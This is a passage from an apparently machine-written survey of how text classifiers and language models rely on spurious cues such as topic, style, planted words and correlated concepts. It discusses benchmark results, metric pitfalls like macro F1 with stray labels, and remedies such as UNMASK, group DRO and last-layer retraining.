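| Original | 4.90 | 12.07 | 11.56 |
| Balanced by removing texts | 3.43 | 7.71 | 9.79 |
| Balanced by adding texts | 2.74 | 4.05 | 9.16 |
| Words masked | 4.41 | 8.28 | 10.29 |

Adding texts worked best and also raised average accuracy on reviews that mention the subject from 79.2% to 80.4%. But most of the bias for style remained, as one would expect if that bias came mainly from genuine evidence. With Llama 2, adding texts lowered the average bias across ten review subjects from 4.2 to 2.9 but raised the bias for music from 5.35 to 8.01.

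### When style is the label and content is the cue

Subject matter can also mislead a classifier of style, as it did with native language and translated text. *Style or Content?* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies this with English translations of the Bible. The classifier predicts which translation a passage comes from, so the passage's wording is genuine evidence and the events it describes are a cue. Because every translation covers the same verses, the researchers could control how much content the classes shared.

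They measure the sharing with

α = 1 − I(C;S)/H(S)

Here C is the passage and S is the translation. H(S) is the uncertainty about the translation before the passage is known, and I(C;S) is how much of that uncertainty knowing the passage removes. Suppose two translations each supply ten passages, four of which appear in both. The translations are equally common, so H(S) is 1 bit. Knowing the passage removes the whole bit for the 60% of texts whose passage appears in only one translation and nothing for the other 40%, so I(C;S) is 0.6 bits and α is 0.4. For any number of translations, α is the fraction of each translation's passages that all the translations share.

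Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large to distinguish the American Standard Version from the Darby translation at several values of α, then tested each model at every value.

| Content shared in training | Tested at α = 0 | Tested at α = 0.4 | Tested at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 94.9% | 63.8% | 55.3% |
| α = 0.4 | 84.2% | 91.5% | 75.5% |
| α = 0.8 | 85.6% | 85.3% | 86.7% |
| α = 1 | 87.4% | 88.6% | 86.7% |

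The model trained without shared content was 94.9% accurate when content predicted the translation, but only 55.3% accurate when it didn't, barely better than guessing. Partial sharing was enough to prevent this drop, since the model trained at α = 0.8 did as well on fully shared content as the one trained at α = 1.

No passage appeared in both the training and the test data, so the first model can't have succeeded by memorising passages. It probably used broader features, such as names and subjects. The researchers assigned the unshared passages in sequence, which could have given each translation different parts of the Bible. A classifier might then associate one translation with kings and battles and the other with apostles. α doesn't capture similarities in subject between passages, because it treats two passages as either identical or completely different.

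To test how much content the models retained, the researchers also froze each model and trained a linear probe on the layer just before its final prediction. The probe had to match a passage in one translation to the same passage in another. It succeeded more than 70% of the time for models trained at α = 0 but less than 10% for those trained at α = 1. When content did not help predict the label, training gradually removed it from this layer, although earlier layers may have kept it.

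The size of the drop to 55.3% depends partly on the choice of translations. Liu and colleagues excluded versions with very archaic or simplified language because these would be too easy to recognise. If the styles were more distinctive, a model would have stronger stylistic evidence and might rely less on content.

### Topic in place of abuse, bias or drug use

In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025), a classifier tended to mark harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people as hateful and to miss hateful tweets about the American alt-right. These errors are consistent with the classifier using a tweet's topic to predict its label, perhaps because of how the developers selected the training data. But the tweets may also differ in how openly they express hostility. The classifier made both kinds of error on tweets about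 Islam, which a simple link between topic and label would not explain.

Testing a hate speech classifier on another dataset may not show whether it relies on shortcuts. *xList-Hate* (2026) reports that detectors often learn shortcuts specific to one dataset, but also that datasets define hate speech differently. A classifier could therefore lose accuracy on new data because the labels follow another definition. A clearer test would use hateful and harmless posts on the same topic, labelled under the original definition.

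A topic can also be part of the evidence for a label without being enough on its own. *BAIT* (2026) asked language models to find passages in news articles that could trigger particular biases in readers. One is declinism, the belief that things are getting worse. A passage that triggers it will often refer to the past, but most references to the past do not suggest decline. Of the passages that models marked for declinism but annotators had not marked for any bias, 35% referred to the past, compared with 11% of random text. For authority bias, 59% of such passages contained a term such as "expert" or "study", compared with 26% of random text.

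*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Sakib and co-authors in which language models inferred drug use from mentions of alcohol or smoking. Drinking and smoking may well be associated with drug use among patients, but the task is to report what clinicians wrote about drugs in their notes. Testing a model on notes that mention smoking but explicitly rule out drug use would show whether it makes this mistake.

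In their main test, Sakib and colleagues changed one word indicating the patient's gender. This altered Llama 3.1 8B's answers in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, for 16 diseases whose diagnosis should not depend on gender. By the swap test, this is an occurrence cue. Some of the answers might have changed after any small edit, so a useful comparison would be to swap a word unrelated to the patient.

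## How the three kinds compare in one benchmark

The studies described so far used different data, models and measures, so their results can't show whether an actor's name misleads a model less than a formal tone does. Zhou and colleagues planted all seven types of cue by similar rules and tested seven models on them. Their benchmark comes closest to a direct comparison, although the tests for the three kinds still differ in ways that affect the results.

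### The data and the planted cues

The benchmark uses three datasets. For Yelp reviews, a model predicts one to five stars, and the five ratings are equally common. Go Emotions contains online comments labelled with 28 emotions. Zhou and colleagues kept four that form a rough scale of intensity: neutral, amusement, joy and excitement. For the beer reviews, a model predicts one of four palate ratings (0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0). The researchers kept only the sentences containing words that annotators had marked as the reason for a rating, so these texts have little irrelevant material apart from what they added.

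| Data | Cues planted | Training texts | Validation texts | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Occurrence | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Yelp, smaller set | Style | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Go Emotions | Occurrence and style | 1,619 | 100 | 680 |
| Beer | Concept | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The Yelp set for style cues is smaller because Llama2-70b had to rewrite every review in it.

All seven cues go with one end of the scale.

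| Type | Planted mostly in texts with high ratings or strong emotion | Planted mostly in texts with low ratings or little emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Single term | "Honestly" at the start of a random sentence | Nothing |
| Synonym | One of 15 phrases, such as "to be frank" | Nothing |
| Category | An opening sentence that names a country as the place of writing | The same sentence with a city |
| Register | Formal rewrite | Casual rewrite |
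| Author | Rewrite in the style of Shakespeare | Rewrite in the style of Hemingway |
| Concept occurrence | A passage about a beer's aroma | A passage about a beer's appearance |
| Concept correlation | A favourable passage about aroma | An unfavourable passage about aroma |

For the first six types, the chance of planting the feature listed in the middle column rises in equal steps from 0% for the lowest label to 100% for the highest, as with "honestly" on Yelp. The other datasets have four labels, so their middle two rates are 33% and 67%. The researchers multiply these rates by λ, set to 1, 0.8 or 0.6.

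Concept correlation works differently. Each palate review gets an aroma review with the same rating, and λ is the probability that the ratings match.

λ varies only in the training data. The normal and anti-test sets always use λ = 1, but the anti-test sets reverse the rates. On Yelp, every one-star review in the anti-test set contains "honestly" and no five-star review does. For concept correlation, the anti-test set pairs palate ratings of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 with aroma ratings of 0.8, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.6.

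### How much "honestly" reveals

At λ = 1, the cue-only accuracy of "honestly" is 40%, because the best rule gets every five-star and one-star review right and all the others wrong. At lower strengths, only a share λ of the five-star reviews contain the word, while the one-star reviews still never do. The cue-only accuracy is therefore

(1 + λ)/5

Cue-only accuracy is 36% at λ = 0.8 and 32% at λ = 0.6, compared with 20% for guessing. It is the same for the other four cues on Yelp because they follow the same rates.

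After training at λ = 1, BERT reached 63.4% accuracy on the normal test, 54.0% on unmodified reviews and 36.4% on the anti-test. The absence of a planted word in the unmodified reviews is also misleading, because every five-star review in the training data had one.

The cue hurt BERT's accuracy much more than it helped. After training at λ = 0.6, BERT scored 61.0% on unmodified reviews, which is probably about what it could reach from the reviews alone. By that estimate, "honestly" raised accuracy by two or three points on the normal test and lowered it by about 25 on the anti-test.

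Zhou and colleagues also used SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among the words of a text, on 100 of the Yelp reviews. At λ = 1, "honestly" added an average of 1.58 to BERT's score for five stars and subtracted 0.85 from its score for one star. The averages for other words were within 0.01 of zero. At λ = 0.8, the effects of "honestly" shrank to 0.53 and 0.23.

BERT did not make full use of "honestly" as a cue. The word never appears in a one-star training review, whatever the value of λ, so a model that fully used the cue would never give one star to a review containing it, and would get every one-star review in the anti-test wrong. To match BERT's 58.6% on the anti-test after training at λ = 0.6, that model would need 73% accuracy on the other four ratings. This is implausible, given that BERT scored 61.0% on unmodified reviews.

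### Results for each kind

Zhou and colleagues compared BERT, which has 0.11 billion parameters, with three larger language models from Meta: Llama2-7b and Llama2-13b, released in 2023, and Llama3-8b, released in 2024. The number before the "b" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama models with QLoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed in compressed form and trains a small number of added ones.

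They also tested three methods designed to resist cues, all with far fewer parameters than the Llama models. A2R and CR base their predictions on selected parts of the text, and AFR gives more weight to training texts that a model gets wrong.

The table gives the drop in accuracy from the normal test to the anti-test, in percentage points, after training at λ = 1.

| Cue | BERT | Llama2-13b | Llama3-8b | A2R | CR | AFR |
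|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yelp** | | | | | | |
| Single term | 27.0 | 55.7 (unreliable) | 5.5 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 27.2 |
| Synonym | 18.7 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 20.4 |
| Category | 26.9 | 7.8 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 24.9 |
| Register | 19.3 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 29.8 | 5.8 | 18.4 |
| Author | 27.1 | 10.6 | 9.9 | 32.6 | 9.0 | 26.4 |
| **Go Emotions** | | | | | | |
| Single term | 71.2 | 20.7 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 27.7 | 69.5 |
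| Synonym | 40.8 | 2.7 | 27.0 | 23.2 | 16.2 | 64.9 |
| Category | 57.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 24.6 | 42.1 |
| Register | 58.8 | 47.7 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 10.4 | 60.0 |
| Author | 55.0 | 35.4 | 57.2 | 52.0 | 18.8 | 54.0 |
| **Beer** | | | | | | |
| Concept occurrence | 12.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 15.5 | 2.8 | 14.9 |
| Concept correlation | 21.7 | 9.1 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 10.3 | 22.6 |

BERT was about equally vulnerable to occurrence and style cues. Its average drop was 24 points for occurrence and 23 for style on Yelp, and 57 for each on Go Emotions.

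The Llama models were less affected by occurrence cues than by style cues. On Yelp, Llama3-8b's score fell by an average of 3 points with occurrence cues and 9 with style cues. On Go Emotions, it fell by 21 points with occurrence cues and 50 with style cues. The contrast is greatest between category and author cues on Go Emotions. The category cue lowered Llama2-7b's score by 2.0 points and the other two Llama models' scores by 0.8 each, while the author cue lowered the three models' scores by between 35 and 57 points. After training with the author cue, Llama3-8b correctly classified only 17.6% of the anti-test comments.

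The countries and cities in the test sets do not appear in the training data, so BERT's large drops for category cues show that it learned more than a list of names.

As the cues weakened, the drop in accuracy became much smaller, though it shrank faster for some cues than for others. Each row below gives the drop for one model and cue.

| Model and cue | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
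| BERT, "honestly", Yelp | 27.0 | 8.5 | 2.8 |
| BERT, category, Go Emotions | 57.8 | 12.8 | 5.3 |
| BERT, author, Go Emotions | 55.0 | 36.3 | 18.6 |
| Llama3-8b, author, Go Emotions | 57.2 | 44.2 | 22.8 |
| BERT, concept correlation, Beer | 21.7 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Llama3-8b, concept correlation, Beer | 27.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

At λ = 1, the strongest setting, the category and author cues reduce BERT's performance about equally, but at λ = 0.8 the author cue reduces it nearly three times as much as the category cue. Results at λ = 1 alone are therefore not enough to rank the cues.

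Concept correlation had almost no effect on Llama3-8b once a fifth of the training reviews had different palate and aroma ratings. When the two ratings always match (λ = 1), the labelled examples don't show whether the label is for palate or aroma. The test at this setting therefore measures which of two rules a model happens to learn when both fit the training data equally well.

### Why macro F1 is misleading here

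Zhou and colleagues compare the Llama models mainly by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the individual labels. On balanced data, macro F1 is usually close to accuracy. On the normal test for Yelp with "honestly", BERT has an accuracy of 63.4% and a macro F1 of 62.5%, while Llama2-7b has an accuracy of 71.9% but a macro F1 of only 51.4%.

Uneven performance across the five ratings can't explain this gap. With five equally common labels and 71.9% accuracy, macro F1 can't fall below about 63%, even if the model gets every example of one rating wrong.

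More likely, Llama2-7b sometimes gave a rating that doesn't exist. BERT can only output one of five ratings, but a Llama model generates its answer as text. The researchers' program takes the first character where the rating should be and converts it to a number, which could be 0 or 7. According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *f1_score*, a standard function for this calculation, includes every label found in the correct answers or the predictions by default. A rating that appears only in the predictions counts as an extra label with an F1 of zero.

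One stray answer in 10,000 is enough to add such a label. If the five real ratings have an average F1 of 72%, two extra labels lower the macro F1 to

(5 × 72% + 2 × 0%)/7 = 51.4%

This matches the published figure exactly, but that may be a coincidence. The figure could be an average of several runs with different numbers of stray labels, and Zhou and colleagues do not say how they calculated macro F1.

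The problem can also exaggerate the effect of a cue. With the register cue on Yelp, Llama3-8b's macro F1 fell by 25.1 points between the two tests, but its accuracy fell by only 8.6. A few stray answers on the anti-test would produce this gap between the two drops even if the model relied no more on register.

It also affects comparisons between models. On the normal Yelp test with synonyms, Llama3-8b has a macro F1 of 70.1% and Llama2-7b 55.8%, but their accuracies are nearly equal, at 70.2% and 70.5%. Llama3-8b was not the better classifier on the normal test, but it was less affected by the cue, losing 1.1 points of accuracy compared with Llama2-7b's 7.6.

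### Larger models were not steadily more robust

The Llama models generally lost less accuracy than BERT, but larger Llama models did not consistently lose less than smaller ones. On Yelp, Llama2-13b lost more than Llama2-7b with synonyms (9.6 points against 7.6), categories (7.8 against 7.4) and authors (10.6 against 5.6). On Go Emotions, Llama2-13b lost less with "honestly" (20.7 against 48.9), synonyms (2.7 against 11.8) and authors (35.4 against 44.7).

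Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For Llama2-13b on Go Emotions, the drop had a standard deviation of about 25 points with "honestly" and also with the author cue. With that much variation, a drop of 20.7 points could easily have been 5 or 45 in another set of runs.

The most striking evidence against larger models is Llama2-13b's 55.7-point drop with "honestly" on Yelp, but the published accuracies are inconsistent. The model scores 72.7% on the normal test, 17.6% on unmodified reviews and 16.9% on the anti-test. Half of the normal test reviews have no planted word, so they are identical in the unmodified set. If the model got only 17.6% of the unmodified set right, those reviews could add at most 17.6 points to its accuracy on the normal test. Even with a perfect score on the other half, its accuracy would be at most 67.6%, which is below the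 published 72.7%.

The three figures therefore can't all describe the same model's answers to the same reviews. The published variance for this result is a division error, which suggests the result comes from a single run. The result should not count as evidence about size or single-term cues.

Llama3-8b is newer than both Llama2 models and was trained on more data, but it lost 27.8 points to concept correlation at λ = 1, compared with 2.4 for Llama2-7b. It also lost more to the author cue on both datasets. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may be more easily misled by subtle features because it detects them better. This would explain the author-cue results, but it fits the synonym results on Yelp less well, because Llama3-8b should also be good at recognising that 15 phrases mean the same thing.

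### Methods designed to resist cues

**A2R** comes from *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021). One part of the model gives each piece of the text a weight. A first predictor receives the whole text, with each piece scaled by its weight, and a second receives only the pieces with the highest weights. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the pieces were whole sentences.

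Category cues barely affected A2R, which lost 0.4 points on Yelp and 0.9 on Go Emotions. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because the country or city appears in a separate sentence, which A2R can leave out without losing any of the writer's opinion. The word "honestly" and style cues are harder to leave out, because "honestly" shares a sentence with genuine evidence and style is in every sentence. A2R lost more accuracy than BERT with the style cues on Yelp.

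However, a shortcut can still hurt A2R when it is in a separate sentence. A2R dropped 15.5 points with concept occurrence, even though the passages about aroma and appearance are also separate from the palate review. One difference is that these passages resemble the genuine evidence much more than a statement about where someone wrote a review does.

A2R might also have failed to recognise the new place names. It has only about 2 million parameters, so it may have learned some of the 150 countries in the training data without learning what countries have in common. Testing it with the training names would settle this. If it still lost almost no performance, sentence selection would be the better explanation.

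**Causal rationalization (CR)**, from *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023), uses the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency to look for a minimal set of words that leads to the correct prediction.

CR's accuracy fell less than BERT's for all 12 combinations of cue and dataset, but CR was also less accurate on every normal test, often by 8 to 20 points. Accuracy on the anti-tests shows whether that trade was worthwhile. CR did better than BERT on all ten anti-tests from Yelp and Go Emotions. For example, it scored 54.7% with the author cue on Go Emotions, while BERT scored 18.7%. On both beer anti-tests, CR scored slightly lower than BERT, so its smaller drops there came entirely from its lower accuracy on the normal tests.

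How CR compares with the larger models also depends on the dataset. On the Yelp anti-tests, Llama3-8b scored between 55.6% and 69.2%, while CR never exceeded 48.0%. On Go Emotions, CR was well ahead with both style cues, scoring 64.1% for register and 54.7% for author, compared with 45.2% and 17.6% for Llama3-8b.

**AFR.** Like the last-layer method that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, AFR retrains only the last layer of a model that has had ordinary training. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) explains that AFR doesn't need a dataset with equal numbers of texts in each group. It uses held-out texts from the same source as the training data and gives more weight to those the model handles badly, assuming that the cue misleads the model on those texts.

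AFR lost less accuracy than BERT in only six of the 12 tests, and mostly by a small margin. One reason may be that the training data lacks the texts AFR needs at λ = 1. No one-star training review contains "honestly", so no weighting can teach the model how to classify one that does. For concept correlation, there are no mismatched reviews at all.

This can't be the whole explanation, because at λ = 0.8 a fifth of the five-star reviews lack "honestly" and about a fifth of the beer reviews have mismatched ratings, yet AFR lost less than BERT in only four of the 12 tests. AFR has worked better on data with naturally occurring cues. Zhou and Zhu, who later tested a new method on two of the benchmark's datasets, report that AFR raised BERT's worst-group accuracy by 11.3 points on CivilComments and 5.5 points on MNLI.

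### Can the three kinds be ranked?

BERT's performance drops less with concept cues than with most others in the table of results. This does not show that concept cues are less dangerous, because Zhou and colleagues tested them only on beer reviews and tested no other kind of cue on those reviews. The reviews contain little except clear opinions on the relevant aspect, and a cue has less influence when the genuine evidence is strong, as the log-odds account predicts.

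The cues also differ in how strongly they indicate the label. The figures below assume that the labels in each dataset are equally common. The last column gives the net share of texts whose cue changes between the normal test and the anti-test.

| Cue | Cue-only accuracy, λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.6 | Guessing | Texts whose cue changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence and style, Yelp | 40% | 36% | 32% | 20% | 60% |
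| Concept occurrence, Beer | 50% | 45% | 40% | 25% | 67% |
| Concept correlation, Beer | 100% | At least 80% | At least 60% | 25% | 100% |

The same value of λ therefore describes a weak cue in one test and a perfect one in another. The two concept cues use the same palate reviews, but they can't be compared directly either. BERT lost 12.4 points with concept occurrence and 21.7 with concept correlation, but the correlation cue reveals twice as much and changes in every review.

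A model may also find the correlation cue hard to detect because, unlike the word "Honestly", it requires interpreting the passage. The 100% figure depends on the model working out the exact aroma rating, which is about as difficult as the main task.

**Go Emotions.** The drops on this dataset are much larger than on Yelp, but that doesn't mean emotion classifiers rely more on cues. For occurrence cues, the training set is about a sixth the size of Yelp's. The four emotions also can't be equally common in the test set, because BERT had an accuracy of 20.3% and a macro F1 of 35.3% on the "honestly" anti-test. If the four labels were equally common, the macro F1 at that accuracy could be at most about 32%.

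If most of the comments are neutral, that would help explain the size of the drops. "Honestly" never appears in neutral training comments but appears in every neutral comment in the anti-test, so a model that had learned to treat the word as a sign that a comment isn't neutral would misclassify almost all of the largest group. A neutral majority would also put the cue-only accuracy above the 50% that equal classes would give.

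The fairest comparison of occurrence and style cues is between the category and style tests on Go Emotions. Both tests use the same comments and rates, and every comment has one of two versions of the cue. This comparison suggests that the Llama models are much more vulnerable to style cues than to category cues, but the tests still differ in two important ways.

The category tests use new names, while the style tests use the same two registers or authors as the training data, so a model can do well on the style cue by learning only how Shakespeare writes. Using the training names for the category cue would have made the tests equally demanding.

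The other is that rewriting a comment can change its emotion. GPT-4 rated how well the Go Emotions rewrites preserved the original attitude, using the same five-point scale as for Yelp. The averages were 4.04 for Hemingway, 4.20 for Shakespeare and 4.05 for formal English, where 4 means "75% similar". There is no rating for the casual rewrites. Zhou and colleagues also mention that long rewrites could be cut off before conveying the full meaning, and that rewriting could add irrelevant material to short texts.

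Llama3-8b's results suggest that the rewriting removed or obscured some evidence. After training with the author cue on Go Emotions, the model was 84.0% accurate on unmodified comments but 74.8% accurate on the normal test, where the style was supposed to help. Weaker evidence in the text would give the style more influence.

Some of the errors on the anti-test may not be errors. In one of the researchers' examples, the Shakespearean version of a short, positive beer review begins "Hark! A brew of wondrous balance". A reader might reasonably call a neutral comment excited if it were rewritten in this style. The anti-test uses the style for every neutral comment but accepts only "neutral" as correct. The author cue may therefore be partly genuine evidence of emotion, and the drop of up to 57 points probably overstates how much the models relied on an irrelevant style.

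This objection is weaker for Yelp, where the labels are star ratings and the extremes are easier to preserve. Llama3-8b again lost more to style cues (9 to 10 points) than to occurrence cues (at most 5.5). However, the style models had less than half as much training data, which could account for some of the difference.

Despite these problems, the benchmark shows that ordinary training made BERT rely on all seven types of cue, and that resistance to one type did not guarantee resistance to another. A2R is the clearest case, with drops of 0.4 and 32.6 points on the same reviews. The data don't support a general ranking of occurrence, style and concept cues by the harm they do.

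### Evidence on newer models

The newest model in the benchmark dates from 2024, and later studies have tested different things. Sakib and colleagues used prompts instead of training a classifier on a planted cue, so any reliance on gender in their gender-swap test came from Llama 3.1 8B's earlier training. Their result shows that a somewhat newer model of similar size can still use an occurrence cue, but it doesn't show how readily the model would learn a new one.

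Research on trained classifiers still often uses old models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, which Ravuru and Srivastava tested in 2026. They found no pattern in SST-2 or IMDB that the classifiers relied on. Their method looks for patterns that recur across many texts, so it could miss a cue as specific as one director's name. Even so, the result suggests that planted cues at λ = 1 may be much stronger than those sentiment classifiers usually encounter.

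*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) also found that larger models were no better protected against spurious correlations. It tested models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on recalling facts and on answering "I don't know" when they had not learned the fact. Stronger spurious correlations in the training data made the models worse at both. All of these models are smaller than the Llama models in the benchmark, so the results offer little guidance about the largest models in use in 2026.

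## Testing a model for a cue and reducing its reliance

A cue's strength in a dataset is a poor guide to how much a model relies on it. Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten MNLI patterns on BERT, and the four with the largest effects had odds ratios of only 3.1 to 3.5. The pattern with the highest odds ratio was the one they could not verify, so anyone cleaning the dataset in order of odds ratio would have started with it.

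A test therefore has to involve both the model and the data. UNMASK, a method Ravuru and Srivastava released in August 2026, does this for cues that a short piece of code can detect.

### Finding a pattern and editing it out

The first step is to collect candidate cues. Ravuru and Srivastava gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, batches of 40 training examples without their labels and asked for up to five surface patterns per batch. For each pattern, GPT-4o also wrote a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. One rule returns true if the second sentence of a pair has more than 1.5 times as many words as the first. Another model, Qwen3-32B, compared each rule with its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. A sample of 5,000 sentence pairs yielded 625 candidates, and removing duplicates and broken rules left 172.

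A computer can apply such rules exactly to every text with little computation. Because testing 172 patterns against three labels would produce some associations by chance, Ravuru and Srivastava used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. They also required an odds ratio of at least 1.5, both in the first 70% of the pairs and in the 30% they had set aside. They then merged patterns that often occur together and kept the ten with the highest combined score for odds ratio, frequency and precision.

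Next they looked at texts that contain a pattern but don't have the label associated with it. If the model gives these texts the associated label unusually often, it may be using the pattern, or the texts may be difficult. To distinguish these explanations, they had GPT-4o remove the pattern from texts while preserving the label. They used the rule to confirm that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B labeled the edited texts without being shown the original labels. They counted a pattern as a shortcut if the edits lowered the model's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, at a significance level of 1%.

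The table shows five of the ten MNLI patterns.

| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Average fall in BERT's probability | Verified for BERT | Verified for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence has a negation word | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
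| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 | No | No |

The result in the last row leaves open whether BERT uses the pattern. BERT's predicted probability fell by almost as much as for negation words, but the test used only 27 edited pairs, compared with 421 for negation. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test this small had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size.

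The edits have other weaknesses. In one pair, the second sentence denies that Nepalese temples can take the pagoda form because "no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". This removed four patterns at once, so the fall in probability can't be attributed to any one of them, which is why Ravuru and Srivastava treat their effects as upper bounds. The edit also left a negation in place, because "cannot" is not among the 21 words in the rule. A model that had learned to use negation in general could still respond to "cannot", which would make the effect look too small.

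The texts that GPT-4o edited were also in the models' training data. A model may be more confident about a sentence it has seen many times than about any new version of it, so part of the fall could come from the editing rather than the loss of the pattern. Editing the same texts just as heavily while leaving the pattern in place would control for this.

On SST-2 and IMDB, the patterns that passed the statistical tests were lists of words such as "excellent" and "terrible". Five of these patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB were common enough to test, and BERT relied on none of them. Editing the training texts changed its probabilities by an average of only 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB, so such edits do not necessarily lower a model's confidence. Because these words are genuine evidence of sentiment, the result shows only that the test did not mistake them for shortcuts. Sentiment classifiers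 may still rely on shortcuts.

On CivilComments, by contrast, removing insults such as "idiot" lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 67 points, the largest effect. Insults are also real evidence of toxicity, so removing them may have made the comments milder. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 edits across MNLI and CivilComments preserved the label, but only five of those involved insults.

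### Retraining on the groups that the rules define

The same rules can divide the training data into groups, one for each combination of a label and the presence or absence of a pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava took the same number of texts from each group and used them in several retraining methods.

For MNLI, a *product of experts* gave the best results on HANS, the test set of misleading word overlap. This method trains the classifier together with a simple model that uses only the patterns, and multiplies their probabilities. When the patterns predict the label, the combined loss is small and the classifier learns little from that text. The most successful version also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%.

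Half of the HANS pairs are entailments, so BERT's original 52.4% was close to what it would get by always answering "entailment". On the pairs that are not entailments, its accuracy was between 1% and 10%, depending on the type of overlap. Retraining raised this to between 19% and 55%, but BERT still got most of these pairs wrong.

For CivilComments, training a new last layer worked better. Worst-group accuracy over 16 groups rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with groups labelled by people, so the automatic rules were no worse. Groups based on a simple word search did worse, at 64.8%. The search used the ten words with the highest PMI, which were all insults.

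On MNLI, retraining the last layer reduced BERT's response to the edits by 62%, but worst-group accuracy also fell, from 62.1% to 37.9%. Evaluators should therefore measure both, because a weaker response to a cue does not guarantee better predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a last layer is too simple to correct patterns spread over three labels. This can't be the full explanation, because Kirichenko and colleagues improved BERT on MNLI with the same basic method, using groups based only on negation. The choice of groups probably matters too.

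A remedy can also shift errors from one kind of comment to another. Compared with simpler ways of finding patterns, UNMASK's groups made BERT, trained on CivilComments with a product of experts, more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identities but less accurate on toxic ones. The average accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other. Whoever runs the platform has to decide whether to accept more missed abuse in return for fewer false alarms.

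### Changing the steps for style and concepts

UNMASK misses style and concept cues, because its rules can't detect them.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits a widely used collection of real and fake news and shows that searching for single-word cues may achieve little. Removing duplicate articles, source tags and the subject field lowered a simple classifier's F1 by only 1.21 points out of 100. Its F1 also varied by only 0.62 points across nine ways of representing the words, with vocabularies that differed 35-fold in size. The audit attributes the remaining signal to register. But the subject field alone had separated real from fake articles perfectly, so subject matter may also contribute. Paraphrasing the articles in one neutral style would help separate the two explanations.

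**Detecting the cue.** Searching for style or concept cues requires a classifier or a language model instead of a line of code. Wan and colleagues, for example, trained separate classifiers to label news for sentiment, style and topic. Such labels contain errors, which make a cue look weaker than it is. Suppose 90% of negative beer reviews and 10% of positive ones are formal, so the odds ratio is 81. If the classifier mistakes the register of 15% of reviews, it will mark 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78% of the negative reviews and 22% of the positive ones as formal, and the odds ratio will appear to be about 12.6. Such errors could push a weak cue below the threshold, so people should check a sample of the labels.

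**Removing a style.** A paraphrase can remove one style but introduce another. When Wan and colleagues had Llama 3 rewrite news without any instruction about tone, the rewriting created a cue that lowered DeBERTa's average accuracy from 80.2% to 11.2%. Evaluators should therefore compare two rewrites of each text, one that changes the register and one that keeps it. If formal-to-casual rewrites lower the probability of "negative" by 12 points and formal-to-formal rewrites lower it by 5, the change of register accounts for roughly 7 points.

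Anyone who tests a model by rewriting texts in a different style also needs to check that the style changed. Three expert annotators recognised explicit changes, such as formal or informal tone, almost perfectly, with an agreement score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The score was only 0.04 when Llama 3 imitated writers of a certain age or gender. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only about six points on these imitations, but this is weak evidence about its sensitivity to an author's age or gender, because the imitations apparently failed.

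To test a model for reliance on concept occurrence, an evaluator can replace the passage about the suspected subject with one of similar length about another irrelevant subject. For concept correlation, the evaluator keeps the passage but changes the opinion in it. Bias@C, the measure that Yuhang Zhou and colleagues used, can serve as a first check that takes less work. The groups for retraining should combine the label with the presence of the subject for concept occurrence, and with the attitude towards the subject for concept correlation.

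### Remedies that need group labels

Once someone has marked the cue in the training data, group DRO can train the whole model on the worst group's loss. In the beer example, training would focus on formal positive reviews until the model handled them as well as another group. Because a small group is easy to memorise, the method adds a penalty that depends on group size. Training a new last layer needs group labels only for its small balanced dataset.

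The table gives results that Zhou and Zhu report for BERT. It includes three methods that do without group labels in training.

| Method | Group labels | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group | MNLI, average | MNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 92.6% | 57.4% | 82.4% | 67.9% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.9% | 69.9% | 81.4% | 77.7% |
| New last layer | Yes | 87.2% | 70.1% | 82.1% | 74.7% |
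| JTT | No | 91.1% | 69.3% | 78.6% | 72.6% |
| AFR | No | 89.8% | 68.7% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CCR | No | 90.0% | 70.7% | 80.7% | 75.2% |

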